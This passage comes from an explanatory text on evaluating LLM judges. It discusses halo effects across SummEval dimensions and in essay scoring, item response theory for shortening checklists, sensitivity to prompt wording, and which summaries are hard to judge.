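The judge's scores can be highly correlated because the qualities themselves go together. A weak summarizer may write sentences that are both ungrammatical and badly organized, and careful readers would give it low scores for both. Evaluators therefore need to compare the judge's correlations with those of people who scored the same texts. If the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.3 and the judge's 0.9, the judge is merging qualities that the experts separate. If the experts' correlation is 0.85, their four scores also count as only about 1.1, and the judge's 0.9 is no cause for concern.

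A low correlation doesn't prove that the judge separates the qualities well, either. Scores picked at random would have a correlation of about 0 and a perfect effective number of four, so the scores for each dimension still have to match human scores for that dimension.

### Newer judges on SummEval's four dimensions

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, made the comparison with people for two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries, with a separate prompt for each dimension. The researchers then treated the scores for two dimensions as if they came from two raters and calculated alpha for each of the six pairs:

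| Source of the scores | Average alpha | Average alpha, ignoring minus signs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

By this measure, both models separate the dimensions about as sharply as the experts do, and much more sharply than the crowd workers. But the models group the dimensions differently from the experts, so they apparently aren't scoring quite the same four qualities. The experts' scores pair coherence with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). Gemma 3's strongest pair is coherence and fluency (0.53), for which the experts' alpha is −0.17. Gemma 3's alpha for consistency and fluency is −0.42. In Qwen 3.5's scores, consistency is separate and the other three dimensions are weakly linked.

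These alphas can't go into the formula for the effective number because they aren't correlations. Suppose a judge gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but an alpha based on squared differences is 0 because fluency is always two points higher. A low alpha between dimensions therefore doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the judge may be using a different part of the scale for each.

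The fluency scores show how much a difference in level can lower agreement. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%. Both models had negative alphas with the experts. Yet they ranked the summaries somewhat similarly to the experts, with Kendall correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Haldar and colleagues think their prompt may have contributed, because it penalizes formatting problems and the summaries are all in lower case. A checklist question about capitalization could have the same effect.

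The models may also distinguish the dimensions better than their scores suggest. The researchers examined the models' internal activity just before each score was given and found partly different patterns for each dimension. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' scores from these patterns. In seven of eight cases, the classifiers agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did on summaries held out from training. For fluency, alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56 with Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 with Qwen 3.5. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from expert scores, but similar classifiers trained with the models' reported scores as input still did worse.

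### Halo effects in essay scoring

Sunkavalli's audit measured halo effects more directly. Each of the Portuguese essays had scores for five competencies, and a statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. If a judge's scores for two competencies tend to exceed their predictions on the same essays, the scores are related in a way that those three factors don't explain. Halo is the average correlation between these differences from the predicted scores.

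In the comparison that Sunkavalli had planned in advance, judges seemed to show more halo than trained people, 0.26 compared with 0.15. But the human figure came from English essays with different scoring categories. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score two sets of the English essays in the same categories as the people:

| English essays | Judges, median halo | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
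| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When judges and people scored the same essays in the same categories, the typical judge showed less halo than either human rater. Sunkavalli doesn't conclude that judges are better, partly because this second check was run only after the first result was known. The figures also depend heavily on the calculation. The human raters' halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered judges. Halo figures from two studies therefore can't be compared unless the texts, scoring categories and calculation all match.

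The audit also tested whether separate calls reduce halo. When six inexpensive judges scored each competency in its own call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo decreased for five of the six. Rao and Callison-Burch designed Autorubric to use separate calls partly to reduce halo. But judges can still confuse qualities when they score them separately. Hu and colleagues' judges scored one quality at a time and still lowered the grammar score when a fact was wrong.

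### Difficult items, unstable prompts and hard texts

Sunkavalli's statistical model belongs to *item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing. These methods treat an exam answer as the result of the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question, and estimate both from all the answers together. For a checklist, the text takes the place of the pupil:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

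Here θ is the quality of the text, b is the difficulty of the item, and a shows how sharply the item separates good texts from bad ones. When θ equals b, the chance of a yes is 50%.

Chen, Sun and colleagues use this model to shorten checklists. An item's information about quality is a² × p × (1 − p), which is highest when half the texts pass. With the same a, an item that 50% of texts pass gives about five times as much information as one that 95% pass (0.25 compared with 0.0475). On one group of financial tasks, 49 items chosen mainly for their information reproduced the ranking of 15 systems as well as 131 items chosen at random.

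This helps rank systems but not decide whether a text is acceptable, because it tends to drop essential items that nearly every text passes. The estimates also require data from many systems. In five of the six collections, a simpler model that gives every item the same *a* described the data adequately, so the differences in *a* between individual items were too uncertain to rely on.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trivial changes to a prompt affect a judge, using a version of the model designed for rating scales. The study compared each original prompt with three altered versions, which had typing errors, line breaks or synonyms added. For seven judges, it measured how much the results varied across the four versions. It also measured how much of the variation in the texts' estimated quality was real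 rather than due to uncertainty in the estimates.

No judge met both standards on every dimension. GPT-4o met both on three of SummEval's four dimensions, but its coherence scores were too sensitive to the wording. All seven judges failed the second standard when rating whether a Topical-Chat reply was understandable. Human raters had also agreed relatively poorly on that question, although it needs only a yes or no.

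More detailed prompts mostly made the judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For naturalness, GPT-4o's variation fell from 0.28 to the acceptable limit of 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned first. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason raised its variation from 0.21 to 0.47. Each figure comes from only four versions of a prompt, so small differences between judges mean little. Choi and colleagues' test is still useful because it is easy to run, and a judge whose scores depend on a line break should be examined before its scores are compared with people's.

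Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied which SummEval summaries are hard to judge. They fitted one model to ratings from eight people and another to ratings from 17 open LLMs with at most 14 billion parameters. A summary counts as hard on a dimension if its actual ratings are far from those the fitted model predicts.

People and judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all on which were hard (0.09). When the researchers used only the experts and the larger judges, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. Consistency was harder for the judges, with 75% of summaries counted as hard, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, at 57% compared with 35%.

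The judges could judge coherence badly and still get a low figure if they all made the same predictable mistake. The measure also assumes that each summary has a single quality that affects all four dimensions. The experts gave the summary with "camera camera camera" a very low score for fluency but full marks for consistency. A model with one quality per summary can't predict both scores well, so the summary would appear hard to judge even if the experts had no trouble with it. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from the experts' ability to distinguish the dimensions.

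Cong and colleagues found that features such as a summary's length, vocabulary and use of numbers partly predict which cases are easy for people but hard for judges. They suggest sending those cases to a human reviewer or a stronger judge.
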